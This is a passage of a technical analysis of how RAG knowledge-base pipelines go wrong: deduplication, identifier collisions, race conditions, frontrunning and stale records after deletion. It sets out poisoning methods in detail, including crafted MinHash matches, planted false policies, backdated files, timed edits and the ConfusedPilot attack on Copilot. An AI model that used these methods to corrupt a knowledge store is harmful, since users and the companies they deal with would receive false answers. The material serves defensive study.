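*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in MemClaw, a live commercial memory store for groups of AI agents. MemClaw's contradiction detector looks for two entries that give different values for the same property of the same thing, then marks the older entry as outdated and links the newer one to it. However, the detector runs only after an entry is stored, while a filter for near-duplicates runs before. "X is A" and "X is B" are almost the same text, so the filter can reject the second statement before it reaches the detector.

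Margalit and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts to MemClaw, a service they built, and its duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries. Both entries got through in only 90 pairs, and the contradiction detector resolved all 90 correctly. The rejection rate overstates the problem, because many rejected entries were exact copies. The researchers attribute the rejections partly to the limited variety of wording in their test, and couldn't separate that effect from the effect of running the filter before the detector. They were also testing their own system, although that makes an unflattering result more credible. They propose checking for contradictions before filtering duplicates, or applying a different similarity threshold to entries that state a property and its value in structured form.

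A company can also lose a correction when it groups duplicates. *Zyda* linked each pair of duplicates and treated all connected documents as one cluster. If a policy changes slightly every year, each version may match the one before it, so the first and latest versions end up in the same cluster even if they no longer resemble each other. A pipeline that keeps only one document per cluster could then keep the oldest version.

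### Identifier collisions in real software

In July 2025, public vulnerability databases listed two vulnerabilities that caused false matches in LlamaIndex, an open-source library for building RAG systems. Both were in readers, components that each import documents from a single source.

The first, CVE-2025-6211, was in the reader for Docugami, a service that divides business documents into structured chunks. Before the fix, LlamaIndex identified each chunk by the MD5 hash of its text alone. NIST's *CVE-2025-6211 Detail* explains that chunks with identical text in different parts of a document could overwrite each other. This could remove legally important content and break the links between chunks and the sections that contain them.

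For example, a policy might have the sentence "Customers must apply within 30 days of purchase" under both "Refunds" and "Exchanges". Both chunks would get the same identifier, so the second would replace the first, leaving the sentence linked only to the section on exchanges. Software that follows the link to give the model more context would fetch the wrong section, or the model might treat the deadline as applying only to exchanges.

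The databases list this as a hash collision, which usually means that two different inputs have the same hash. Here the inputs were identical, so a stronger hash function would not have helped. The developers instead added the chunk's XPath, its position in the document's structure, to the text before hashing. LlamaIndex's *Docugami* code still uses MD5.

The fix prevents identical sentences in different sections from overwriting each other, but the new identifier still doesn't include the document's name. If two contracts made from the same template contain the same clause in the same position, both chunks get the same identifier. The reader returns both because it processes each document separately, but a later step that used this identifier as its database key would keep only one.

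Sources differ on which LlamaIndex versions are affected. NIST's description covers versions up to 0.12.28, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-6211* (2025) covers every version before 0.12.41. Miggo's *CVE 2025 6211* lists the first fixed versions as 0.12.41 of the main library and 0.3.1 of the Docugami reader, a separate package. A team that relied on NIST's figure might wrongly assume that version 0.12.30 was safe.

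The second flaw, CVE-2025-3044, affected a reader that downloads research papers from the preprint site arXiv. The reader saved each paper under a file name derived from a hash, and NIST's *CVE-2025-3044 Detail* reports that papers with the same title could overwrite each other. An attacker could exploit this fairly easily by posting a paper with the title of an existing one. If a search returned both and the reader downloaded the attacker's paper last, it would replace the original. LlamaIndex now hashes the title together with the paper's arXiv identifier. GitLab's *CVE-2025-3044* (2025) lists the fixed versions as 0.12.28 of the main library and 0.3.1 of the papers reader.

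Both flaws were found in a real product. In the GCVE (2025) record for the second, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, puts exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage and rates the technical impact as partial. None of these records lists a victim.

LangChain, another popular library, has a related weakness in its default settings. A function documented in LangChain's *index* skips documents it has already loaded, identifying each one by a hash of its content and metadata. The default hash is SHA-1. The documentation warns that a motivated attacker could craft two different texts with the same SHA-1 hash, and advises new applications to use a stronger function, such as SHA-256 or BLAKE2b. LangChain also shows a warning to developers who use SHA-1.

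This attack has a narrow use because the attacker has to write both texts. Finding a text that matches the hash of an existing page, such as the company's own policy, is much harder. But a dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless and a hostile version of a product guide with the same hash. If the supplier replaced the hostile version with the harmless one after the pipeline had loaded it, the pipeline would skip the replacement. Staff who checked the source would see the harmless guide while the assistant quoted the hostile one. This scenario is an inference from LangChain's warning, and it also requires the metadata of the two versions to match.

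If a company changes the hash function but keeps the old index, every document gets a new fingerprint, and the pipeline loads the whole collection again as if it were new. LangChain therefore tells developers to change the index at the same time.

### Tampered thresholds and crafted matches

Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks on deduplication that nobody has tested. In the first, the attacker changes the thresholds in the pipeline's settings. A low threshold makes the filter discard distinct documents, while a high one lets near-copies through. The attacker could also change the threshold for just one source to suppress its content.

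The basic reasoning is sound, and developers of training datasets have seen a similar effect without an attacker. *FLUX* (2026) tested six settings for how often its filter could mistake a new sequence for a duplicate, from one in ten trillion to one in ten. When the filter was too coarse, it removed unique content.

Even without tampering, though, a normal filter would treat the refund correction as a duplicate. One of the thresholds that Nguyen and colleagues discuss applies to Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. They give 0.90 to 0.95 as the usual range. The correction changes one of 600 characters, so its similarity to the old page is 599/600, or 0.998, which would exceed even a threshold of 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.70, as in their example, would make the filter also treat texts that differ much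 more as duplicates, such as a policy with a quarter of its wording changed.

Lowering the similarity threshold for a wiki suppresses that source if the filter keeps the first copy, because the filter then blocks new wiki pages that resemble older documents. If the filter keeps the latest copy, it instead deletes the older documents when similar wiki pages arrive.

In the second attack, an attacker writes a document that MinHash wrongly matches with a genuine one, so the filter discards the genuine document. Nguyen and colleagues describe this attack on NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for preparing training data, but knowledge bases can also use MinHash to remove duplicates. In one variant, the attacker copies 87 per cent of a document's character sequences and changes the rest to reverse its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues say this is enough to pass a similarity threshold of 0.85.

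The numbers don't quite work. If two texts have the same number of sequences and share a fraction *c* of them, their Jaccard similarity is

J = *c* / (2 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.87, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.77. The attacker would have to copy about 92 per cent of the sequences to reach the 0.85 threshold. If the 87 per cent is the Jaccard similarity itself, it passes the threshold, but the attacker would have to copy about 93 per cent.

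The attack is still feasible, because the attacker can copy the whole document and add to it. A full copy of the 600-character refund page would stay above 0.85 with up to about 105 extra characters at the end, enough for a sentence saying that the period is now 180 days. The filter must also keep the attacker's version, so under a keep-first rule the pipeline has to process that version before the genuine one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving the false document an earlier date, which works only if the pipeline sorts by a date the attacker can set. A customer usually can't backdate a ticket, but someone with access to a shared drive may be able to change a file's date.

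Another variant raises the probability of an accidental match to one in a million, which they say would cause the loss of thousands of legitimate documents. If that is the chance for each document, a dataset would need a billion documents to lose one thousand. Some training datasets are that large, but a company with 100,000 documents would lose an average of 0.1 documents.

### Deduplication as a defence against poisoning

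Several attacks plant more than one text, but removing duplicates doesn't always stop them. Zou and colleagues tested this defence against PoisonedRAG, which plants five texts per question. They calculated a SHA-256 hash for every text in the store and removed any repeats. The attack's success rate didn't change, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) also tests this filter and describes it as common practice when loading documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares it with other methods.

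A MinHash filter probably wouldn't do much better. PoisonedRAG's texts for one question all start with a copy of that question, but most of each text differs from the others. Two 200-character texts that share only the 25-character question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.06. Shared names would raise this a little, but it would stay far below 0.85.

A filter that compares embeddings is more likely to catch the five texts, because they all make the same claim. But genuine documents, such as a refund policy and its FAQ, often make the same claim too. A similarity threshold low enough to catch the paraphrases could also delete one of these documents, and comparing embeddings can't distinguish the false group from the genuine one.

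An attacker can avoid deduplication by planting only one document. CorruptRAG does this with a document that claims to have the latest data. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which one document explains why a fact supposedly changed and cites several authorities that appear to be independent. The repetition is inside a single record, where deduplication doesn't check for it.

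Exact deduplication still stops a customer from filling the top five results by sending the same ticket five times. It makes the attack only slightly harder, since a language model can reword a ticket in seconds. It is mainly useful for removing accidental copies, which nobody has reworded to avoid the filter.

### Safer rules

Deciding which near-duplicate to keep by arrival time alone fails in one of two ways. Suppose the pipeline receives the editor's correction and, separately, a ticket in which a customer has copied the corrected policy but changed 30 days to 180:

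| Rule | Editor's correction | Customer's altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first | Discarded | Discarded |
| Keep the latest | Replaces the old policy | Replaces the real policy |
| Replace only an older version from the same source | Replaces the old policy | Stored separately as a ticket |

Keeping the first copy stops the customer from replacing the policy, but it also blocks the editor's changes. Keeping the latest copy lets anyone who can submit a ticket delete a wiki record from the knowledge base. The third rule handles both texts correctly because it doesn't use similarity to decide what to replace.

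This rule requires an identifier based on where a text came from. Mistral AI's *Document model* describes one that software calculates from a stable source identifier and a locator for the text's position in the source. The identifier stays with the chunk from loading to search. As with authors' names, the connector has to take the source identifier from the source system. Otherwise, a customer could type the wiki page's identifier into a ticket. LangChain's function doesn't let developers set the identifier directly, but it has an optional field for a document's source, which it can use to find and remove older versions.

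The pipeline also needs a way to determine which version is newer. The wiki's revision number is more reliable than the load time, because an old version can arrive late. If the store has revision 18 with the 30-day period, the pipeline can reject revision 17 whenever it arrives. This doesn't protect against a dishonest editor, because the pipeline would accept their false figure as revision 19.

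With source-based identifiers, copies from different places all stay in the store, so crowding is still possible. The pipeline can link near-duplicates instead of deleting them and let the search return only one from each group, preferably from the most trusted source. In the example, the altered ticket would be in the same group as the wiki policy, so the model would receive only the policy. If the pipeline groups two texts wrongly, staff can undo the link without having to reload a deleted record.

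The links in MemClaw work similarly, since the service marks an older entry as outdated but keeps it. In tests by Margalit and colleagues, the newer of two contradictory entries replaced the older one, which suits agents that all have the authority to update a fact. If a company used this rule for every source, a customer's ticket could mark the refund policy as outdated. It would be safer to let only a new version of the wiki page do that and to send contradictions between sources to a person for review.

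## Race conditions when several jobs load at once

A rule that lets only a newer version of the wiki page replace the stored one can fail when another job writes at the same time. The pipeline looks up the stored version, compares it with the new one and then writes, and another job may write between those steps. The result then depends on the order in which the jobs finish, which is a race condition. The store can end up with the wrong text even when every job works as its developers intended. Such faults are hard to reproduce because the same jobs usually finish in a harmless order the next time.

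Pipelines run several jobs at once in normal operation. *PULSAR* (2026) describes a search system for business documents in which urgent uploads from analysts, hourly updates and slower background updates compete for the same processors. Urgent jobs interrupt the others, which later resume where they stopped. By then, the text that an interrupted job holds may have changed at the source.

### An older job overwrites a newer version

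Suppose the example company reloads its whole wiki every Monday from 9:00, in addition to the hourly runs. The reload reads the refund page before the editor's correction at 9:20, but it has thousands of pages to embed and doesn't write this one until 10:10:

| Time | Weekly reload | Hourly run | Refund period in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Reads the page (90 days) | | 90 days |
| 10:01 | Still embedding | Reads the page (30 days) | 90 days |
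| 10:03 | Still embedding | Writes 30 days | 30 days |
| 10:10 | Writes 90 days | | 90 days |

The last write replaces the newer text with an older version. The hourly run has already moved the watermark to 10:00, so the 11:00 run doesn't request the page, which last changed at 9:20. Neither job reports an error, and the assistant answers "90 days" until someone edits the page again or the next weekly reload replaces the old text.

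### Two jobs insert the same page

If an hourly run takes more than an hour, the next one may start before it has finished. Both might then find a new page about holiday refunds:

1. At 11:00:10, the late job searches the store for the page and finds nothing.
2. At 11:00:11, the new job makes the same search and also finds nothing.
3. At 11:00:12, the late job inserts the page.
4. At 11:00:13, the new job inserts it again.

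If the database gives every record a new identifier, it now contains two copies, which can take up two of the top-k results. If a later update finds and deletes only one copy, the other remains as a stale record.

Race conditions also affect systems that store people and things as nodes in a graph. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a RAG engine built on the PostgreSQL database, looks up each name, then its aliases, and adds a new node only if neither exists. Jobs working on the same name at once can create two nodes for one person, such as "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage".

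If both jobs calculate the same identifier for the page, the second insertion can replace the first. Qdrant documents this behavior for its vector database, also called Qdrant. Replacement is useful when a message queue delivers the same task twice, but it doesn't stop the weekly reload from overwriting the correction, because the reload's 90-day text has the same identifier.

### An update leaves a gap

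*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends updating a document by deleting all its old chunks before splitting, embedding and inserting the new text, so that no old fragments remain. But the store has no version of the document between the deletion and the insertion.

Suppose the editor corrected both the refund policy and the refund FAQ. The 10:00 run deletes the old chunks of both at 10:02:00, waits 40 seconds for the embedding model, and inserts the new chunks at 10:02:40. A question about refunds at 10:02:20 still retrieves five records, but with those two documents gone, the score needed for the top five falls from 0.71 to 0.60, as in the earlier example. A rambling ticket that mentions 180 days and scores 0.62 would then reach the model without the genuine policy. If the job crashes during those 40 seconds, the policy stays missing until someone reloads it.

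*Search Is Not Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that also deletes the old search chunks before embedding the new text, but reports that updates take less than a second. A pipeline can shorten the gap further by computing the new embeddings before deleting the old chunks.

LangChain works in the opposite order, writing the new version before deleting the old one, and its documentation warns that searches made in between may return both. Its "incremental" setting keeps this period short by deleting as it goes, while its "full" setting deletes only after writing every batch. During a long reload, the model might receive both "90 days" and "30 days". That is probably safer than a gap, because the store at least contains the true figure, but the old chunk can outrank the new one.

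### A late change falls behind the watermark

Databases group related changes into a transaction, and other programs see none of them until the transaction commits. If the wiki records when a change began instead of when it committed, a slow transaction can slip past the connector. Suppose the editor had saved the refund correction just before ten o'clock:

1. At 9:59:58, the editor presses "save", and the wiki gives the page that timestamp.
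2. At 10:00:01, the connector requests all pages changed since 9:00. The correction hasn't committed, so the wiki doesn't include it.
3. The connector saves 10:00:01 as its new watermark.
4. At 10:00:03, the transaction commits, and every visitor to the wiki can see "30 days".
5. At 11:00, the connector requests pages changed since 10:00:01 and skips the correction, whose timestamp is three seconds too old.

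For a connector that reads at time *W* and saves *W* as its watermark, the pipeline misses any change for which

timestamp ≤ *W* < commit time

This race has the same effect as deliberately moving the watermark forward, but it happens without tampering. The usual precaution is to subtract a margin *m* from the watermark *W* and request everything changed since *W* − *m*. With a five-minute margin, the pipeline catches every transaction that commits within five minutes of its timestamp, but it also rereads up to five minutes of pages it has already loaded.

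Real connectors have to choose between rereading documents and skipping them. In January 2026 a customer asked why Microsoft's Azure AI Search kept reprocessing old PDFs whenever new ones arrived. A Microsoft support moderator replied that this was expected. Files that arrive too quickly share a timestamp, so the service moves its watermark back and reads some of them again. That wastes processing time, but losing a document would be much worse. For database tables, Microsoft also supports the database's own change tracking, which follows committed changes and so doesn't depend on a timestamp in the row.

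### Why vector stores make this harder

An ordinary database can prevent many of these faults by grouping related changes into one transaction, but RAG systems often spread one document over several systems that don't share a transaction. *Search Is Not Retrieval*, for instance, describes a system that keeps embeddings in a vector database, longer passages in a document store, and the links between them in a third place. A search during an update could match a new embedding but fetch the old passage, or find no passage.

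LangChain documents a similar mismatch between the vector store and its *RecordManager*, a separate list of which documents LangChain has written to the store and when. LangChain warns that a write to the list may succeed while the matching write to the vector store fails. A later run that relies on the list would then skip a document that isn't in the store.

LangChain also uses this list to clean up. Each run records its start time, stamps the documents it writes or confirms, and then deletes old versions stamped before that time. LangChain warns that if two runs are so close together that the clock shows the same time, the second may fail to delete what the first wrote. It describes this as unlikely, because its timestamps are very fine, runs normally take more than a few milliseconds, and the document would have to change between them. Its warning about clocks that move backwards is more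 serious. The timestamps must always increase, and should come from the database server, or the cleanup may cause "data loss". A backward jump could make a new record look old enough to delete.

The "full" setting deletes every document that the current run didn't receive, so LangChain marks it as unsuitable for parallel jobs. If two jobs each load half of the wiki, the second to start can delete the half that the first has already written.

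Vector databases have to update an index as well as the records. *When More Cores Hurts* (2026) tested what happens when insertions and searches run at the same time, after loading and indexing 5 million embeddings. Milvus and Qdrant put new embeddings in a separate area without an index and compare each query with every embedding there. Weaviate adds them directly to the HNSW graph that searches are using. All three use locks, which make a search wait while another operation changes the data it needs. Searches per second fell by 23 per cent in Milvus, 38 per cent in Weaviate and 51 per cent in Qdrant. Locks cause part of the slowdown, but developers can't simply remove them because they prevent races inside the database.

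Large databases also run on several machines, and a change takes time to reach all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to expect a delay of seconds to minutes before searches can find new embeddings.

### Read consistency in Milvus

Milvus lets developers choose how much delay a search may tolerate. Zilliz's *Consistency Level* explains the method for the company's hosted version of Milvus. Each machine that answers searches keeps a service time, and it has received every change made before that time. Each search has a guarantee time, and the machine must wait until

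service time ≥ guarantee time

The four consistency levels differ in how they set the guarantee time. Suppose the pipeline writes the 30-day correction at 10:05:00, a customer's question arrives at 10:05:02, and the machine that answers it has received changes only up to 10:04:58:

| Level | Guarantee time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10:05:02, the latest time | Waits, then finds the correction |
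| Bounded | 10:04:57, slightly earlier | Searches at once and may miss it |
| Session | The last write by the same client program | Searches at once and may miss it, because the assistant wrote nothing |
| Eventually | A minimal value, so no check | Searches at once and may miss it |

The default is Bounded. The table uses the five-second tolerance given in Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel* reference page. Strong gives the most accurate results but slows searches. Session guarantees only that a program can see its own changes, so it helps a pipeline check its work but doesn't help an assistant that connects separately.

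A few seconds' delay hardly matters when staff are correcting a refund policy that was wrong all morning, but it matters more when they are trying to hide a harmful record. In the threat model of *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), an attack succeeds if a search for the target question retrieves the planted record before the system isolates it, so any delay in hiding the record gives the attack more time.

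The delay can also cause the pipeline to insert duplicate records. In the example of the holiday refund page, the two jobs had to search within about two seconds of each other to insert it twice. If their searches allow a five-second delay, the second job could search four seconds after the first has inserted the page and still find nothing. A pipeline that checks for existing records should therefore use Strong consistency for those checks, even if the assistant uses a faster level. This follows from the definitions of the levels, but Zilliz's pages include no test of it.

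### How common the faults are

The best evidence that such faults occur in real software comes from Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*. They read 1,671 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 15 open-source vector databases. They removed those that didn't fix a bug, split those that fixed several, and ended up with 1,463 confirmed bugs.

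Nearly half of the bugs, 711, were in the software that handles queries. Of these, 23.3 per cent, or about 166, were coordination problems, a group that includes races, components working from out-of-date information, and mismatched data formats. The text gives no separate figure for races. Storage accounted for 182 bugs, where competition between simultaneous operations was also among the causes. About 75 of the storage bugs were faults in how the software converted, checked or restored data. In one, a power cut left a database unrecoverable.

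Only 58 bugs, or 4 per cent, were in the indexes. One recurring cause was that an index failed to update when the underlying data changed, so searches returned stale entries. Xie and colleagues argue that index bugs matter more than their number suggests, because they can show up as wrong results elsewhere. Of all bugs, 57.3 per cent made the database behave incorrectly and 15.1 per cent made it crash. Users may never notice incorrect behaviour such as a search that leaves out the current refund policy, whereas they do notice a crash.

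These figures count bugs that developers found and fixed, not how often users received a wrong answer. The team took only the most recent pull requests from Milvus and Vespa, which together supplied about half of the total. The count probably understates races, because developers can't easily fix a fault they can't reproduce. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems*, describe vector database testing as still in its infancy. They point out that approximate search makes a simple right-or-wrong test ineffective. A missed record may come from a bug or from the normal inaccuracy of the index.

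Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured how long a vector store is inconsistent during an update when it writes the metadata and the embedding in two separate transactions. Their test store held 50,000 documents with 128-dimensional embeddings. The inconsistency lasted 3.54 milliseconds on average with this split design, and zero with a unified design that updated both in one transaction.

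The benchmark used PostgreSQL tables for both designs and didn't include a separate vector database. The 3.54 milliseconds is exactly the split design's average write time, so the figure seems to count the entire write as inconsistent. The zero follows from how transactions work and isn't a measurement. It also doesn't mean that the store matches the wiki, because the unified design can't load a correction until a connector has fetched it.

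Even taken at face value, 3.54 milliseconds is a tiny risk. If a page changes once an hour, the chance that a randomly timed question falls within that period is

0.00354 / 3,600 ≈ 1 in a million

The serious case is an update whose first write succeeds and second fails, because the data then stays inconsistent until someone repairs it. Budigi and Sirigiri identified seven ways synchronisation can fail in the split design but didn't measure how often any of them happens. They say the split design needs about 1,800 lines of code to keep its parts synchronised, compared with 120 for the unified design.

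### Races that an attacker could cause

Most of these accidents would be hard to cause on purpose. To make the weekly reload overwrite a correction, an outsider would have to know when the editor was going to make the correction and slow down the right job at that moment. Sending hundreds of large attachments might slow the pipeline, but the attacker would have little control over which page it affected. Causing a late commit requires influence over the wiki's own database, and anyone with access to the pipeline's saved state has an easier way to hide a change.

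An attacker needs no special access to cause a double insertion. A customer could send the same false policy by email and as a ticket at the same moment, hoping that neither job finds the other's copy. The gain is small, because slightly rewording the second copy also gets it past an exact duplicate check.

The gap during an update is more useful to an attacker who can question the assistant. A customer with a 180-day ticket in the store could ask about refunds every ten seconds and save any wrong answer as a written promise. About four of those questions would fall within a 40-second gap. The company could limit how often one customer asks, or shorten the gap to a fraction of a second. These attacks are all theoretical, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a deliberate race against a RAG loader.

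Researchers have demonstrated a related race in AI agents, the time-of-check to time-of-use attack, in which an attacker changes something after the software has checked it but before the software acts on the result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews two studies of such attacks. One introduced 66 test tasks, and its combined defences reduced the rate of these flaws from 12 to 8 per cent. The other showed that the race was common and exploitable in ten open-source agents that use a web browser, because a page can change between an agent's plan and its action. A pipeline that scans a web page for hostile text and then downloads it again for storage would have the same weakness. It can avoid this by storing the copy it scanned.

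### Frontrunning

If a pipeline copies its sources on a known schedule, an attacker can exploit the timing without needing a bug. The attacker makes a false edit just before the copy, so the pipeline captures it even if moderators remove it a few minutes later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, calls this frontrunning, and Trail of Bits applied the same term to Ask Astro.

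Carlini and colleagues studied the official copies of Wikipedia, which developers of language models use as training data. English Wikipedia produces them on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each work through a block of articles in numerical order, and the whole process takes nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, and the speed hardly changes from one copy to the next. An attacker can therefore estimate when the software will reach an article:

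expected time = start of this copy + (time last reached − start of last copy)

If the software copied an article 6 hours and 10 minutes after starting last time, it will copy it at about the same point this time. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article is copied, so the team inferred the times from which edits appeared in the previous copy. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of these inferred times. Allowing for errors in both, the team conservatively estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy, on average.

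An edit fails if it comes after the copy or if someone reverts it beforehand. For one article, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 − P(reverted before the copy), if the edit is in time
P(success) = 0, if it is too late

About 32 per cent of the reversions in the team's data took more than an hour. With the best choice of timing, an average of 6.5 per cent of articles were open to the attack. For the other languages the team studied, the share ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made enough edits to poison all of these articles. The team made no edits and reported no actual attack, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

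Timing an edit to a company's wiki or help forum can be much easier than timing one for a training dataset, because an hourly connector may run exactly on the hour. But a published training dataset keeps the false edit permanently, while the next run can correct a knowledge base. Suppose someone changes the refund page to 180 days at 9:58 and an editor reverts it at 10:10. The 10:00 run loads the false figure, and the 11:00 run replaces it. With a run every five minutes, the most frequent schedule that Azure AI Search allows for database tables, the false figure would disappear by about 10:15.

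However, more frequent runs load more short-lived mistakes, though each one stays only for a short time. An edit that lasts twelve minutes and starts at a random time has a one-in-five chance of being on the page during an hourly run, but a run every five minutes will always load it. Frequent runs therefore remove most of the attacker's advantage from good timing.

### Remedies and their costs

A version check on each write stops the weekly reload from overwriting the correction. In the manual for Apache Solr, an open-source search engine, *Partial Document Updates* calls this optimistic concurrency. *Optimistic Concurrency* describes how a program reads a document and its version number, changes its own copy, and sends it back with the same number. If another program has changed the stored document in the meantime, Solr rejects the update, and the first program must start over by reading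 the document again.

Retrying repeats work, which may include embedding the page again. Developers also have to write the retry carefully, because if the weekly reload only fetched the new version number and resent its 90-day text, Solr would accept it. The job must first check whether its text is out of date by going back to the wiki or comparing the wiki's own revision numbers. Microsoft's *Manage concurrency in Azure AI Search* describes a similar check for resources such as indexes and data sources, but developers shouldn't assume that this also protects individual documents.

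A unique constraint makes the database reject a second record with the same key, so two jobs can't both insert the holiday refund page. The database has to check the key on every insertion, and the pipeline needs an identifier from the source. The constraint doesn't help with old text that arrives late under the correct key, so it works best with a version check.

Developers can also give each document a single writer. *post-graph-rag* does the slow work of reading and embedding text in parallel but writes the results to its graph in order. This slows loading, though the paper doesn't measure by how much. A company can lose less speed by sending all changes to one page through the same queue while other pages use other queues. The writer still has to check versions if an old job can join the queue after a new one.

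An atomic swap closes the gap between deletion and insertion. The database prepares the new version before any search can use it, then switches all new searches to it in one step. *TigerVector* (2025), which adds vector search to a graph database, collects changes in a temporary store and builds a new copy of the index from them. It deletes the old index only after every running transaction can see the new one. Until then, each search uses the index and also compares the query directly with the recent changes. The method needs extra storage during the swap and adds comparisons to each search.

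*PULSAR* uses a simpler marker for individual documents. It adds a document's fingerprint only after storing every page, so searches can leave out documents that are still loading and avoid answers based on half a document. For a document to stay available during an update, a system would also have to keep the old version searchable until the new one has its fingerprint.

If text, metadata and embeddings are in one database, a single transaction can do the same job. Budigi and Sirigiri recommend this for recent and frequently used documents, but they accept that one PostgreSQL server isn't enough for hundreds of millions of documents. They suggest a specialised vector database for the rest, which brings back some of the work of keeping two systems synchronised.

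None of these methods stops frontrunning, because the false edit is the newest version when the connector reads it. Carlini and colleagues propose copying articles in random order. They estimate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. They assume that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit.

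They also propose holding each copy for a while and applying corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 per cent. A training dataset can easily be delayed by a day. At the example company, the same delay would leave the assistant quoting 90 days until Tuesday morning, unless someone approved the editor's correction sooner.

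## Stale records left after updates, deletions and permission changes

The assistant in that example would get the correction on Tuesday, because the connector could still read the corrected page on the wiki. If the company instead deletes a page or restricts who may read it, the connector may find nothing new to copy, and the old record can stay in the store for months.

If a record is a copy of version *v* of item *i*, it can be stale for a reader *u* in three ways:

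| Kind | Condition | Example | Does a request for items "changed since 9:00" reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | The source has a later version of *i* than *v* | An editor corrects the refund period | Yes |
| Deleted | *i* no longer exists | The company removes its page on holiday refunds | No |
| Permission withdrawn | *u* may no longer read *i* | A manager stops sharing a salary spreadsheet with all staff | Often not |

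After the manager restricts the spreadsheet, the record's text is still correct and some people may still read it, so the pipeline has to update the record's access list instead of deleting the record.

These conditions don't cover documents that a separate, later document overrides. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is unpatched. The search finds the original warning about the flaw, but the note announcing the fix ranks 420th of 2,300 documents because it uses different words. The system answers that the flaw is unpatched, even though its copy of the warning matches the source. Comparing the store with its sources can't catch this error, so someone has to record that the fix overrides the warning.

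### Why deletions get lost

If *S* is the set of items that now exist in the source and *W* is the watermark, a "changed since" request returns

{*i* ∈ *S* : modified(*i*) > *W*}

A deleted page is no longer in *S*, so the request can't return it, even if the deletion was recent. The connector receives the same response it would if the page hadn't changed.

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, automatically detects changed files in Azure Storage but doesn't track deletions, according to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*. Customers can use a "soft delete", which marks a file as deleted but keeps it until the service has removed the matching record. They must set this up before the indexer first runs. Otherwise, records of files deleted before setup stay in the index, and Microsoft suggests building a new index.

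Soft deletion can also fail, because the service removes a record only if it processes the file while the file is marked as deleted. If Azure Storage keeps marked files for seven days and the indexing job is broken for eight, the record stays in the index. Renaming a folder in one type of storage doesn't change its files' timestamps, so the index keeps the old addresses. Restoring a deleted file doesn't change its timestamp either, so a valid document can stay missing from the index.

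Soft deletion also doesn't work when one file produces several search records, as happens with chunking, so the customer has to send separate deletion requests to the index. A user report, *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, describes a removed file that disappeared from the first index but stayed in the final index of chunks. Another report, *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data* (lakshmi, 2024), describes an assistant that kept answering from a deleted document even after a reset and a new run. Both reports describe accidents in a real product, with no sign of an attacker.

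Chunks can also go stale when a page gets shorter. Suppose the old refund page produced chunks 1 to 4, and the corrected page produces only three. A pipeline that overwrites records with the same number replaces the first three and leaves the old chunk 4. If that chunk contains "refunds within 90 days", the assistant can still quote it, even though the update finished without an error.

Copies of deleted chunks may remain elsewhere. A database often keeps each record on several servers, and its backups hold older versions. If the company restores last night's backup after a crash, the records deleted this morning come back unless the pipeline deletes them again. Some systems also deliberately keep a history of every document. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that a search over all of this storage can return old versions beside current ones, and its own search method returns only published documents.

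### Deletion markers in vector indexes

Removing a point from an HNSW graph also removes the links that searches use to reach its neighbours. Many vector databases therefore only mark the record as deleted at first. A search can still pass through the marked point but leaves it out of the results. A later cleanup removes the point and repairs the links around it.

Until cleanup, a deleted record's text and embedding stay on disk, where anyone who can read the storage files may find them. A backup made before then copies them too. Microsoft says a background process in Azure AI Search physically removes deleted documents every few minutes.

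Marking a record invalid protects readers only if every search checks the marker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of five memory systems for AI agents, uses the term "retrieval-time validity" for whether a record is still current when the system reads it. Earlier research examined whether deletions finish, but not whether an agent still acts on a record that its store has marked invalid.

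A success message doesn't prove that a record was deleted, either. Maganti (2025), a Microsoft support moderator, says Azure AI Search reports success even when asked to delete a document that doesn't exist. A pipeline that sends the wrong identifier will therefore log a successful deletion while the real record stays. A safer test is to look up the record afterwards and run a question that used to retrieve it.

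### Withdrawn policies and deleted reports

Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, tested a refund policy that an outside editor had changed from 30 days to 180 without approval. After the pipeline loaded the false version, Eric withdrew it at the source, but all five queries still retrieved the 180-day text. After the searchable copy was rebuilt, none of five queries did. The test used one policy and simple word matching instead of embeddings, so the result follows almost directly from the design. It illustrates how a list of sources can show a policy as withdrawn while the model still receives it.

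*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports the same gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In its scenario, a dishonest employee saves a false sales report on a shared drive, waits for Copilot to index it and then deletes it. Copilot continued to give the false figures, with a link to a page that no longer existed. In the published example, the answer also named the author of the genuine report. A reader couldn't trace the employee through the link, though an administrator might still identify them from the drive's logs.

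The team asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and timed how long deleted material stayed in its answers:

| What the team removed | False report | Genuine report |
|---|---|---|
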